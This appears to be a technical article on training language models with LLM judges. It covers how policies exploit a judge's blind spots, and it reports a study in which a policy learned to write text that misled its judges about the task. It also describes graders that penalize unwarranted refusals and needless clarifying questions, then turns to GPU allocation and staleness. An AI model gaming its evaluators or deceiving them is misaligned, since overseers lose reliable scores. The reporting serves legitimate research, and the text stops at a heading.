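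Across the judges the team used to train policies, fidelity correlated with the policies' average test results at 0.92 to 0.96 on the three benchmarks, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy. But there were only a handful of judges, most of them versions of the same two Qwen3 models. The judges' accuracies on HelpSteer3 were also all between 73% and 76%, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect. Fidelity itself depends on how one compares reasons. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, *R-Align* reports 12% spurious correctness, less than half the share that Wang and colleagues found.

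The team also trained judges on their reasons. A judge received a reward of 1 only if its verdict was right and a second model, gpt-oss-120b, found that its reasons matched the reference. Training on verdicts alone raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised its spurious correctness from 40.0% to 46.9%. Training on both verdicts and reasons raised accuracy to 76.3% and lowered spurious correctness to 29.2%.

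The next table averages the results for *R-Align*'s policies over two groups of tasks. The first covers mathematics, science, code and precise instructions, where a program can check the answer. The second covers conversation, where language models score the responses.

| Judge that trained the policy | Five tests with checkable answers | Three tests of conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before RLHF) | 57.8 | 47.4 |
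| 8B, no judge training | 57.2 | 59.6 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 53.7 | 64.1 |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 55.4 | 66.8 |
| 14B, no judge training | 56.0 | 64.4 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 55.8 | 65.2 |
| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 57.0 | 69.5 |

Training the judge on reasons rather than verdicts improved both averages at both sizes. Over all eight tests, the policy from the 8-billion-parameter judge trained on reasons scored 59.7, slightly more than the 59.4 from the 14-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts. Better training thus made up for the judge being little more than half the size. But none of the judges raised the checkable average above its starting point. The whole gain comes from tests that language models score, and a policy trained to get high scores from one language model may also get them from another.

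### How a policy comes to exploit its judge

A benchmark counts all wrong verdicts equally, but they have very different effects in training. If a judge is right on 80% of benchmark pairs and makes its mistakes at random, a better response still wins 80% of its comparisons with a worse one. The better response therefore gets a higher reward on average, and the errors average out over more comparisons.

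The second judge has a blind spot. It takes a certain flaw, say unwarranted confidence, for a virtue, and is wrong whenever exactly one of two responses has it. Additional comparisons only repeat the mistake, and the optimizer makes the flaw more common. If a share $p$ of the policy's responses have the flaw, the judge's accuracy on pairs of them is

$$1 - 2p(1-p)$$

This falls to 50% when half the responses have the flaw and returns to 100% when all of them do. At that point the judge ranks the policy's responses perfectly, but every response is worse than it would have been without the flaw.

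The *Beam Model Technical Report* derives how fast such a behaviour spreads under GRPO. Suppose responses with the flaw receive rewards $g$ standard deviations above the others. Subtracting the group's mean gives them an average advantage of $g(1-p)$ and gives the others $-gp$. Each kind of response also moves the policy in proportion to how often the policy produces it, so the two effects are $p \cdot g(1-p)$ and $(1-p) \cdot (-gp)$. The difference between them sets the growth of the flaw's log-odds $L = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$:

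$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\, g\, p(1-p)$$

where $\kappa$ is a constant of the training recipe. A rare flaw spreads slowly because the policy seldom produces it and so seldom earns a reward for it. If $g$ stays the same, growing from 1% of responses to 10% takes about seven times as long as growing from 10% to 50%. A run can therefore look healthy for a long time and then deteriorate quickly.

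Reflection fitted the constant on a single run and measured the other quantities on a few dozen groups of responses before training. Its predictions of how much each part of the reward would rise correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs. The same approach predicted which misbehaviours would spread under a given reward, so Reflection could change the reward or filter the data in advance.

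Researchers had already seen policies over-optimize scalar reward models. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reference model in place of people, both to label the data for smaller reward models and to score the policies trained on them. As training went on, the smaller model's reward kept rising while the reference model's score began to fall. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a simple case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores. The policy apologized more and more until training collapsed.

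### Beam's three attempts

Reflection had this problem with a generative judge. It went through three versions of its recipe for Beam's alignment teacher, the version of Beam it trained on helpfulness and safety. The last column describes the teacher's Elo rating on held-out prompts.

| Version | Main change from the version before | Held-out Elo during training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | Peaked early, then collapsed as the policy exploited its judge |
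| 2 | Stronger judges and stronger reference answers | Stopped rising early |
| 3 | Fixes for the ways in which the policy gamed the reward | Rose throughout and ended above all earlier runs |

The stronger judges and reference answers were introduced together and may have prevented the collapse, but progress became steady only after people found and penalized specific exploits.

Those fixes probably include the two graders whose penalties multiply the preference reward. Reflection had trained the model on tasks that required asking a simulated user for missing information, and the model then began asking needless questions in ordinary conversations. One grader penalized such padding. The other penalized withheld content, such as an unwarranted refusal or a request for clarification when the model could have answered. Each penalty's weight depended on how often human labelers agreed with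 the grader's objections.

The starting point of reinforcement learning may also have differed between versions. Reflection repeatedly improved the fine-tuning stage, which raised the Elo rating before any reinforcement learning by about 100 points. Making the reasoning in the fine-tuning data more concise did not raise this initial rating, but it made the rating climb much faster under the same reinforcement learning recipe. Comparing the three versions therefore does not isolate the effect of a stronger judge.

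### Controlled experiments with reasoning judges

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested that effect more directly. The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, labelled the training data for smaller Qwen3 judges and later scored the policies trained on those judges' scores. The Qwen3 judges scored responses one at a time from 0 to 9. Some gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning and then went through reinforcement learning.

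All policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up severely over-optimized. Most received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge but poor scores from the reference judge. With larger judges, the reference judge's scores peaked higher and declined later, but neither larger judges nor rubrics written by the reference judge prevented the decline.

| Judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's score for the policy by the end |
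|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitation first | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitation first | 89.3 | High |

How often a judge agreed with the reference on fixed data did not predict how the policy trained with it would turn out. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, yet their policies ended at opposite extremes. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the reference more often than the successful 4-billion-parameter judge did.

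But the high scores in the last two rows are misleading. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the policy trained with the 4-billion reasoning judge and found that, instead of carrying out the user's request, it had learned to write text that misled the judge about what the task was and how well the response fulfilled it. The judge's instructions already contained rules against such manipulation, and adding more did not stop it from working on the reference judge.

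The deception also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used as a judge in training. GPT-4.1 judges Arena-Hard v2 by comparing pairs of responses, and the prompts are different. The policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6% there on creative writing, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. The policies trained from two other base models did not reach the same level, so the outcome also depends on whether a policy happens to discover the trick.

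The reasoning judges were harder to fool with simple tricks. But they had learned to reason like the reference judge and probably shared its weaknesses, so a trick that fooled one also fooled the other. Longer reasoning raised both the judges' agreement with the reference judge and the scores it gave the policies. Judges with 8 billion parameters that wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens reached agreements of 79.9, 86.0 and 89.3, respectively. Because the highest policy scores came from such tricks, the rise in scores is not good evidence that the responses improved.

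*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* reports nearly the opposite result for creative writing. The researchers trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter reference judge, itself trained on votes on Reddit stories. At every size, judges that reasoned were more accurate on fixed data than judges that only named the winner. The researchers trained the policies with online direct preference optimization (DPO), in which the policy writes two new responses per prompt and the optimizer raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that only named the winner produced the better policy.

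With a judge and a policy of 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained with a non-reasoning judge reached a peak Elo of 961. The policy trained with a reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460, below the 542 of a policy whose reasoning judge was untrained. Some half-trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than the fully trained one. Extra training made these judges more accurate on stories written by people but apparently less useful on the policy's own stories.

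The two experiments conflict less than they seem to. The reasoning judges for creative writing were trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts alone. Liu and colleagues' judges also failed when trained that way, and succeeded, by the reference judge's standard, only after imitating its reasoning. The results for judges without reasoning are harder to reconcile. The creative-writing runs were shorter, at about 460 steps compared with up to 1,200, so exploitation had less time to develop. The reference judge in those runs also names a winner without reasoning, as the small non-reasoning judges do, so it may favor the same responses. A limited follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive.

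### The argument for a large judge

The case for spending more compute on the judge has four premises:

1. A larger judge, or one that reasons longer, ranks responses more accurately.
2. It remains more accurate on the policy's own responses, even after training has adapted the policy to it.
3. More accurate rankings produce a better policy.
4. The same compute would improve the policy less if the developer spent it on more rollouts or more training steps.

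Benchmarks support the claim about accuracy well, and there is some evidence that larger judges also produce better policies. In the *R-Align* experiments, moving from an 8-billion-parameter judge to a 14-billion-parameter one raised the policy's overall average by 1.0 to 2.0 points, depending on how the judge was trained. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found that larger judges without reasoning kept improving a 4-billion-parameter policy, even when the judge was bigger than the policy. All of these results rely at least partly on language models as evaluators.

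None of these experiments holds total compute fixed, so they don't test the trade-off between judging and rollouts. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) examines how to divide a fixed sampling budget between prompts, responses per prompt and training steps, but its rewards only mark responses as right or wrong, and it does not count the compute used for scoring.

Suppose the policy and the judge each have 8 billion parameters, responses have 1,000 tokens, and the judge reads 1,500 tokens per response. Raising the judge's output from 43 to 982 tokens, the range that Liu and colleagues tested, adds roughly 17% to the FLOPs of a training step. The same FLOPs would allow about nine responses per prompt instead of eight. A ninth response reduces random error slightly but doesn't correct the judge's blind spots, so longer reasoning looks like the better use of compute if it removes even a few of them.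 It would add more than 17% to training time, though, because generating tokens is slower than reading them.

The most serious objection is that the judge may become less accurate as the policy adapts to it. Any fixed judge's preferences differ somewhat from people's, and a policy trained against it for long enough will learn to exploit the difference. On this view, a larger judge only delays the decline, as happened with Liu and colleagues' judges without reasoning. *EvoRS* (2026) makes the related point that a judge that is accurate on fixed data may still fail to distinguish between a changed policy's responses to the same prompt.

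A KL penalty is one possible remedy for over-optimization, but it restrains improvements as well as exploits. When Liu and colleagues added one to their runs with non-reasoning judges, the policies still over-optimized.

The developer can instead update the judge during training. In *J-Zero* (2026), one model writes tasks, a second solves them, and a third judges the solutions and adapts to the latest version of the solver. The judge's average accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 92.6% to 94.0% during training, with the largest gain in chat, so adapting did not make it worse at judging other models. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes a reward model that receives the policy's internal activations and adapts as they change.

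*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that even an updated judge may settle on the same errors as the policy unless the updates draw on outside preferences or a deliberate search for exploits. Every two weeks, Reflection collected new human ratings of the latest policy's responses to 200 to 300 prompts, and it periodically used these ratings to recalibrate its judges. At first the raters' overall preference depended most on whether a response covered everything, but staying focused became more important as the policy improved, so a judge calibrated only once would have kept rewarding coverage.

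Held-out evaluation shows when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep, though it does not prevent exploitation. It works only if the evaluator does not share the judge's weaknesses, and the results with GPT-4.1 show that even a language model from another company can share them. Reflection therefore checked its automatic ratings against human preferences. The ratings predicted that Beam would win 56.5% of comparisons with GLM-5.2, another open model, and human raters preferred it in 56.3%. Such checks need little human work. With one pair per prompt and five annotators per pair, a two-week round of labels takes 1,000 to 1,500 human judgments, fewer than the 2,048 judge calls in a single step of the Nemotron recipe.

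## Dividing accelerators between the policy and the judge

How many accelerators a judge needs depends on how fast the policy produces responses and how much the judge writes about each one.

### The balance condition

Suppose one set of GPUs samples responses while another runs the judge. Let $G_p$ be the number of GPUs in the first set and $G_j$ the number in the second, and let each GPU write $v_p$ or $v_j$ tokens per second. If a response has $L$ tokens, the policy finishes $G_p v_p / L$ responses per second. If the judge writes $T$ tokens per call, it finishes $G_j v_j / T$ calls per second. Each response needs $k$ calls, so the two keep pace when

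$$\frac{G_j v_j}{T} = k\,\frac{G_p v_p}{L} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{G_j}{G_p} = k\cdot\frac{T}{L}\cdot\frac{v_p}{v_j}$$

$T$ includes only the tokens that the judge writes, but reading also takes time. A developer should therefore measure $v_j$ on real judge calls, where the time spent reading lowers it.

The following example uses the same lengths as the calculation for Nemotron 3 Super. The speeds are hypothetical and inversely proportional to the number of active parameters in the policy (12 billion) and the judge (22 billion).

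| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Judge calls per response, $k$ (circular comparison) | 1 |
| Tokens the judge writes per call, $T$ | 2,000 |
| Tokens per response, $L$ | 5,000 |
| Policy's speed per GPU, $v_p$ | 1,100 tokens per second |
| Judge's speed per GPU, $v_j$ | 600 tokens per second |

The ratio of judge GPUs to policy GPUs is 1 × 0.4 × 1.83, or 0.73. With 320 GPUs in machines of eight, the judge should get 136 and the policy 184. The policy then finishes 40.5 responses per second and the judge 40.8 calls. If the judge had only 64 GPUs and the policy 256, the policy would finish 56 responses per second but the judge only 19 calls, so judging a batch of 2,048 responses would take 107 seconds instead of 50.

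The next table changes one quantity at a time.

| Change to the example | Judge GPUs per sampling GPU | Judge's share of the two sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 42% |
| All pairs in a group of 16 ($k$ = 7.5) | 5.5 | 85% |
| Responses of 15,000 tokens | 0.24 | 20% |
| Judge writes 8,000 tokens per call | 2.9 | 75% |
| Judge with 3 billion active parameters | 0.10 | 9% |

The comparison scheme determines $k$ before training starts, but $L$ and $T$ can change as the policy learns. If responses triple in length and the judge's output stays the same, a split that was right at the start gives the judge about twice the share it needs.

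A large judge also has to be allocated GPUs in large blocks. At 16 bits per parameter, the 235 billion parameters of NVIDIA's Qwen-based judge take up 470 GB. Holding them requires at least six 80 GB GPUs, and in practice one copy takes a whole machine of eight. A developer with three such machines has to give this judge at least a third of them, even if the formula yields a smaller share.

If training runs at the same time on its own GPUs, it must also keep up with the policy's generation. Training processes the tokens that the policy wrote, so if each training GPU processes $v_t$ tokens per second, the required ratio of GPUs is $G_t/G_p = v_p/v_t$.

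### NVIDIA's fixed splits

NVIDIA's documentation for the RLHF stage of Nemotron 3 Super lists 72 machines with eight GPUs each. Of these, 32 machines generate responses and 8 run the reward environment, which includes the judge. The other 32 presumably train the policy, since no other large job remains, but their role is not documented.

Two other recipes support this reading. NVIDIA's *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)* lists 109 machines for the model's main reinforcement learning stage, with 72 for sampling and 5 for reward environments, which again leaves 32. NVIDIA's guide for the larger Nemotron 3 Ultra explicitly states that 32 machines train the policy, although these have four GPUs each.

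| Stage | Sampling GPUs | Reward GPUs | Training GPUs | Reward share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super, main stage | 576 | 40 | 256 (by subtraction) | 5% |
| Super, RLHF | 256 | 64 | 256 (by subtraction) | 11% |
| Ultra, RLHF teacher | 112 | 80 | 128 | 25% |

In the RLHF stage for Super, the judge has a quarter as many GPUs as sampling does. NVIDIA's judge has almost twice as many active parameters as the policy, so by the balance condition this split suits responses about seven times as long as the judge's output. If the judge writes 2,000 tokens, those responses would average 14,700 tokens, which the stage's limit of 49,152 allows. The stage also included tool-use tasks, which NVIDIA lists separately from the judge's comparisons. If those tasks need no judge calls, $k$ is less than 1 and the judge needs fewer GPUs.

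The split for Ultra's RLHF teacher implies a much heavier judging load. The policy and the judge have the same number of active parameters, so 80 judge GPUs for 112 sampling GPUs would be balanced if the judge wrote about 0.7 tokens for every response token. But NVIDIA assigns the same 20 reward machines to a stage with 256 machines in total, where those 20 also run other judges, so the 25% share may be a convenient default rather than the result of tuning.

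The ratio for Super is uncertain too. A later training guide, also titled *Nemotron 3 Super*, lists 100 machines for the RLHF stage instead of 72, without giving the split.

### What sharing and separating GPUs waste

NVIDIA's recipes use disaggregated placement, in which each stage has its own GPUs. The alternative is colocated placement, in which all stages take turns on the same GPUs. A colocated system samples a batch of responses, moves the policy to CPU memory, loads the judge, scores the responses, and then loads what it needs for training. Each stage uses the whole cluster while it runs, so the developer doesn't have to decide how to split the GPUs between stages.

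Wu and colleagues report that swapping a 32-billion-parameter model takes 30 to 60 seconds. Two swaps of 45 seconds would take 7.5% of a 20-minute step. They consider the delay negligible in ordinary training, where sampling and training take tens of minutes, but not when the recipe resamples. Some recipes discard groups whose responses all receive the same reward, since GRPO learns nothing from them, and sample new ones until the batch is full. Each additional round requires a swap back to the policy and another to the judge, so four rounds need seven swaps, which take 3.5 to 7 minutes. As the policy improves, more groups consist entirely of good responses, so the recipe has to resample more often.

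The other waste in colocated placement comes from the longest responses. If each response grows by 50 tokens per second, an average response of 5,000 tokens takes 100 seconds, but one of 40,000 tokens takes more than 13 minutes. Most GPUs are idle or nearly idle in the meantime, and they can't start judging until the last response ends. The judge's longest assessments cause a second wait, and each round of resampling repeats both.

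Keeping both models loaded would avoid the swaps, but they may not fit. At 16 bits per parameter, Nemotron 3 Super takes up 240 GB and its judge 470 GB. The total of 710 GB exceeds the 640 GB on a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs, before counting the models' caches. *RLHFless* (Wei, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) lists running out of memory, switching delays and interference between models as the risks of sharing GPUs, and idle GPUs as the drawback of separating the models.

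Disaggregated placement needs no swaps, but the stages depend on each other. At the start of a step, the judge has no responses to score, and the training GPUs have to wait for a full batch of rewards. In *ReFlow*, Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) measured this idle time while training a 4-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Even without a judge, GPUs were idle for up to 60% of a step, depending on the split between sampling and training.

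A developer who rents GPUs can release idle ones instead of finding work for them. Wei and colleagues do this with a system that starts and stops copies of the policy as needed. It groups prompts with similar expected response lengths so that some copies can finish early. Compared with an existing system, they report costs up to 44.8% lower and training up to 1.35 times as fast. Their design assumes a scalar reward model. A large judge would be harder to start and stop for a few minutes at a time, because each copy has to load hundreds of gigabytes of weights first.

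### Staleness

Most disaggregated systems fill the idle time by running the stages asynchronously. The policy starts on new prompts while the judge and the training GPUs are still processing earlier responses. By the time a response enters training, the policy has changed. A response's staleness is the number of policy updates between its generation and its use in training.

Judging adds to staleness. Suppose the policy takes four minutes to write a response, the judge takes two minutes to return a verdict, and the response waits another two minutes for the batch to fill. If the training GPUs update the policy every four minutes, the response is two updates old by the time it is used for training. If the judge takes six minutes, the response is three updates old. If the judge has too few GPUs to keep up, responses get even older as its queue grows, until the software stops the policy from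 starting new ones.

Training on stale responses is less reliable because an earlier version of the policy wrote them. GRPO's clipping limits the damage, but clipped tokens contribute nothing to the update. According to Tian and colleagues, training still has to wait for long responses when staleness is limited to one update, but allowing much more can make training unstable, and each increase in overlap saves less time. Wu and colleagues prefer to keep training synchronous, partly because many engineers see staleness as one more thing to worry about.

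Reflection accepted staleness in the main reinforcement learning run for Beam, which covered coding and other tasks with tools. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that the run used 3.9 to 5.4 GPUs to generate text for each GPU used in training, and that the team changed the number of training GPUs several times. Reflection also recorded which version of the policy wrote each token. The largest source of staleness was differences between responses in the same group, since some took much longer than others and continued under newer versions of the policy. The queue before training contributed less.

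GRPO compares responses within a group, so it matters if different versions of the policy generated them. If a newer version generated most of one response, part of that response's advantage may reflect the policy's general improvement rather than anything particular to the response. Adding judge GPUs would not help, since the differences arise during generation.

### When the judge can start

The comparison scheme affects how long the judge waits, since each call in a circle or all-pairs scheme needs two finished responses, while pointwise judging or comparison with a fixed reference needs only one. The figures in the table come from counting pairs rather than from measurements, and they assume a group of 16 responses that finish in random order.

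| Responses finished | Calls the judge could have started, fixed reference | Calls the judge could have started, circle or all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 16 | 25% | 5% |
| 8 of 16 | 50% | 23% |
| 12 of 16 | 75% | 55% |
| 15 of 16 | 94% | 88% |

When half of the responses are ready, the judge can have started half of its calls if it is comparing responses with a fixed reference, but less than a quarter if it is comparing them in a circle. After the last response arrives, a fixed reference leaves one call and a circle leaves two, which can run at the same time. Comparing all pairs leaves 15, which can also run at the same time if the judge has enough free capacity. In a tournament, the last response may still have four rounds ahead of it, which must run one after another. If a call takes 40 seconds, the tournament needs up to 160 seconds after the last response, whereas the other schemes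 need about 40.

A developer could shorten the wait in a circle by pairing responses in the order they finish, but the rewards would then depend partly on their length.

The balance condition compares average rates, so it doesn't account for when calls arrive. Two schemes with the same number of calls need the same judge capacity on average, but the circle's calls arrive later and closer together. With the circle, a separate judge will be idle for longer at the start of a step and busier at the end, unless it can judge responses from other steps in the meantime.

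### Adjusting the split during training

Tencent's G-Core (Wu et al.) combines the two placements. It divides the GPUs between the policy and the judge while responses are sampled and judged, so resampling does not require swapping the two models. All GPUs then work together on training. The policy does not change until the whole batch is ready, which avoids staleness.

G-Core sets the initial ratio with a simple rule, such as dividing the GPUs in proportion to active parameters. For a policy with 12 billion active parameters and a judge with 22 billion, this gives the judge 65% of the GPUs. The rule is equivalent to the balance condition when the judge is called once per response and writes as much as the policy. In the worked example, the judge writes only 40% as much, so it should get 42% of the GPUs.

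The initial ratio does not have to be exact, because G-Core monitors how busy the GPUs are and gradually moves some from underused roles to others. Wu and colleagues argue that no calculation made in advance can replace this adjustment. Responses often get longer during training, and it is hard to predict how the length of the judge's reasoning will change with them.

According to its abstract, G-Core has been used to train models for features of Tencent's messaging app WeChat and reduces idle time, but the abstract gives no measured speedup. The design is plausible, but there is little evidence of how much it improves on a well-chosen fixed split. Gradual adjustment also cannot fix the imbalance within a step, when the judge has little work at the start and the policy has little at the end.

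### Moving GPUs within a step

PivotRL, a training system by Zhao and colleagues, addresses that problem by moving GPUs between sampling, judging and training several times per step. In the run they examine in detail, all GPUs start by sampling responses. As finished responses accumulate, some GPUs switch to judging. When a batch of rewards is complete, a fixed number of GPUs switch to training, then return to sampling.

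To switch GPUs quickly between the policy and the judge, PivotRL keeps copies of both models in CPU memory across the cluster. A GPU that changes roles discards one model and loads the other. Data that would be slow or impossible to rebuild, such as the optimizer's running statistics, moves to CPU memory until the GPU needs it again. Unfinished responses go back into a queue, and other GPUs continue them from the last token after recomputing only the cache.

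PivotRL loaded a model with 1.5 billion parameters in about one second and one with 122 billion in nine seconds, while G-Core took 30 to 60 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter model. Most of G-Core's extra time probably goes into preparing the software to run the model, and PivotRL keeps much of that preparation for reuse. Copying G-Core's model would take only about a second, because it occupies 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter and Zhao and colleagues cite a link speed of 63 GB per second.

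#### The rule for moving a GPU

Training takes priority once a batch is ready. Otherwise the planner considers giving GPUs to whichever of sampling and judging has more unfinished texts relative to its speed. It estimates the overall throughput as

$$R = \frac{n_p + n_j}{n_p/R_p + n_j/R_j}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of unfinished responses and judgments, and $R_p$ and $R_j$ are the tokens per second that the policy and the judge write in total. This is a weighted harmonic mean, so a slow role with much work to do pulls it down sharply. The planner then compares the gain over the next 60 seconds with the tokens lost during the move:

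$$\text{benefit} = 60\,(R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{now}}) - \tau \sum_i R_i$$

$\tau$ is the duration of the move in seconds, and the sum is over the model copies that have to stop for it. The planner chooses the move with the largest benefit and does nothing if no benefit is positive.

Suppose 300 responses and 100 judgments are unfinished. Each time GPUs move between the policy and the judge, they stop for four seconds. At 6,000 tokens per second, they would have generated 24,000 tokens in that time.

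| Allocation | Policy, tokens per second | Judge, tokens per second | Overall throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 30,000 | 5,000 | 13,333 |
| After one move to the judge | 24,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
| After a second move | 18,000 | 11,000 | 15,529 |

The first move gains 2,667 tokens per second, or 160,000 in a minute, which far exceeds the loss. Throughput rises because the judge was the bottleneck, even though the cluster as a whole now writes fewer tokens. The second move would lower overall throughput, so the planner leaves the GPUs where they are.

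The formula counts unfinished texts without considering how many tokens remain to be generated, so a response that is about to end counts as much as one that has just begun. The planner can correct a bad move later, but each correction stops some GPUs again. The 60-second window is also adjustable. Zhao and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 600 seconds and found stable results between 60 and 120. With shorter windows the planner rarely moved GPUs, and with much longer ones it moved them for tiny gains.

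#### Comparison with fixed placements

Zhao and colleagues tested four policy-judge pairs on 32 to 128 GPUs. For the disaggregated baseline, they tuned each pair's fixed split for the highest throughput. The last column shows what the judge would have received under G-Core's initial rule.

| Policy | Judge (active parameters) | GPUs for sampling / judging / training | Judge's share of sampling and judging GPUs | Share by active parameters |
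|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 9B (9B) | 8 / 8 / 16 | 50% | 86% |
| 7B | 30B (3B) | 12 / 12 / 8 | 50% | 30% |
| 32B | 30B (3B) | 16 / 16 / 32 | 50% | 9% |
| 72B | 122B (10B) | 32 / 32 / 64 | 50% | 12% |

In all four cases, the judge received as many GPUs as sampling, although its size relative to the policy varied greatly. Active parameters therefore don't predict the split well here. In the last three cases, the split may be equal simply because the judge generated much more text than the policy. In the first case, if speed depended only on active parameters, an equal split would be balanced only if the judge generated a sixth as much text as the policy. That seems unlikely, because the judge may generate up to 20,000 tokens and the policy only 15,000. Either the larger model ran faster than its size suggests, or the search for the best split was coarse. The paper does not list the other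 splits tested. If a better fixed split exists, PivotRL's advantage over fixed splits is smaller than reported.

PivotRL processed 1.81 to 2.05 times as many tokens per second as colocated placement, 1.50 to 1.95 times as many as the disaggregated splits, and 1.66 to 1.97 times as many as a hybrid in which sampling and judging take turns on one set of GPUs and training runs on another.

Simpler rules achieve part of this gain. The next table shows throughput relative to the fixed disaggregated split for two policy-judge pairs.

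| Rule for moving GPUs | One pair | Another pair |
|---|---|---|
| Never move them | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lend idle training GPUs, half to sampling and half to judging | 1.55 | 1.27 |
| Move GPUs when a role's cache memory is over 80% or under 10% full | 1.31 | 1.05 |
| PivotRL's planner | 1.95 | 1.61 |

Lending out the training GPUs while they wait for a batch provides roughly half of the improvement and needs no planner. The rule based on memory use does worse than lending alone, which is a reason for caution about systems that rely on measures of how busy each role is. But the result does not apply directly to G-Core, which monitors hardware use over longer periods and makes gradual changes.

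The hardware may also affect the result. The experiments used NVIDIA's H20, which has far less arithmetic speed than an H100 but slightly more memory bandwidth. Training depends mostly on arithmetic speed and generating text mostly on memory bandwidth, so training takes longer relative to generation on an H20 than on an H100. On an H100 cluster, the best fixed split would probably give training fewer GPUs, so there would be fewer training GPUs to lend.

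#### Does the policy still learn as well?

A gain in throughput can be lost if the policy learns less from each response. Zhao and colleagues compared rewards and accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, across PivotRL, colocated and disaggregated runs. The curves nearly overlapped when plotted against training steps, but PivotRL reached the same levels in about 30 hours, while the other two needed more than 50.

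PivotRL and the disaggregated baseline both allowed responses to be up to two updates old, while colocated placement ran its stages in sequence. The similar curves therefore suggest that this much staleness did little harm. However, AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a small loss of quality would be hard to detect.

The more important limitation is that all the prompts were mathematics problems, and the reward was the sum of the judge's reward and a rule-based check of the answer. A policy can learn a great deal from the check alone, and the check also leaves it less to gain from exploiting the judge. The experiment therefore can't show whether staleness is equally harmless when a judge supplies the whole reward for writing letters or stories.

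The throughput results should transfer more easily, since hardware speed depends on the length of the texts, not their subject. But in these runs the judge could start on each response as soon as that response was complete. In a circle, judging would start later, so a fixed judge pool would be idle for longer and moving GPUs might save even more. Nobody appears to have measured this.

### Judging as a shared service

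A developer can run one judge as a service for several training runs instead of giving each run its own. DistRS and RollArt, two systems from 2026, compute rewards this way. Zhao and colleagues object that such a service needs additional hardware outside the training cluster. They also argue that it suits rewards that many users can share, such as those computed by running code in a sandbox, but not judges, which developers often adapt to a single run and may have to update frequently. The service also doesn't remove the imbalance between sampling and training.

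Training runs with different criteria can share one copy of the judge, because a developer can set the criteria in the judge's instructions and change those instructions in each call. A separate copy is necessary only if the runs need judges with different parameters. NVIDIA's guide for Nemotron 3 Ultra explicitly supports using one judge for many training jobs. For example, the RLHF teacher and the instruction-following teacher use the same judge and can train at the same time.

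Sharing a judge between runs saves GPUs when the runs need it at different times. Suppose each of four runs keeps 40 judge GPUs busy for a quarter of the time. Separate judges would need 160 GPUs. If the busy periods are independent, three or more runs overlap only 5% of the time, so a shared pool of 80 would be enough for the other 95%. A team with a single run gains nothing from sharing, because its judge is idle just as often whether it runs inside the cluster or outside, and PivotRL could use those GPUs for sampling.

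A judge can also run as a separate service without being shared. This lets NVIDIA scale each judge independently, and a judge that runs out of memory does not crash the software that coordinates training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar arrangement. In Beam's main reinforcement learning run, the judge reviewed only responses that had passed automated checks, and could overrule the pass, so the number of calls per response, $k$, was the share of responses that passed. If a policy improves from passing 30% of the time to 60%, the judge needs twice the capacity for the same number of responses. A separate service can add that capacity without changing the training cluster.

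The judge service then has to be reliable. Reflection could configure its system to mark a response as failed if its judge request still failed after several retries, because otherwise a pass that the judge hadn't reviewed could earn a reward. With this setting, an overloaded judge would delay the step and waste the compute used to generate those responses.

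## How long responses may grow

Responses often get longer during RLHF, and the added tokens can go into the final answer or the reasoning trace. The final answer grows if the judge prefers longer answers, but the trace can grow even though the judge never reads it. A developer should record the two lengths separately because their growth has different causes and different effects on compute.

### When the judge prefers longer answers

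People also prefer a longer answer when the added text covers more of the question, so a judge has a length bias only if it favours longer answers more than people do. Reflection had to correct for its judge's preference for longer responses when it trained Beam. The policies that Hong and colleagues trained with long-reasoning judges also wrote longer answers, and their lead on AlpacaEval disappeared after correction for length.

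Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3 models with the reasoning mode switched off, so only the answer could grow. With ordinary GRPO, the 8-billion-parameter model's average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of open-ended requests, doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. The 4-billion-parameter model's answers on AlpacaEval grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens, while its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9. These runs used a scalar reward model, so a generative judge's bias toward length could be smaller or larger.

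Length bias also lasts longer than most flaws in a judge. The pressure to add needless lists, for example, ends once every response has one, but responses in a group almost always differ in length. If the judge compares them with each other, the policy can keep gaining reward by writing more, however long its answers already are. Comparing each response with a fixed reference instead weakens this pressure once nearly all responses are much longer than the reference, because they then all benefit from the bias about equally.

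### When the trace grows although nobody scores it

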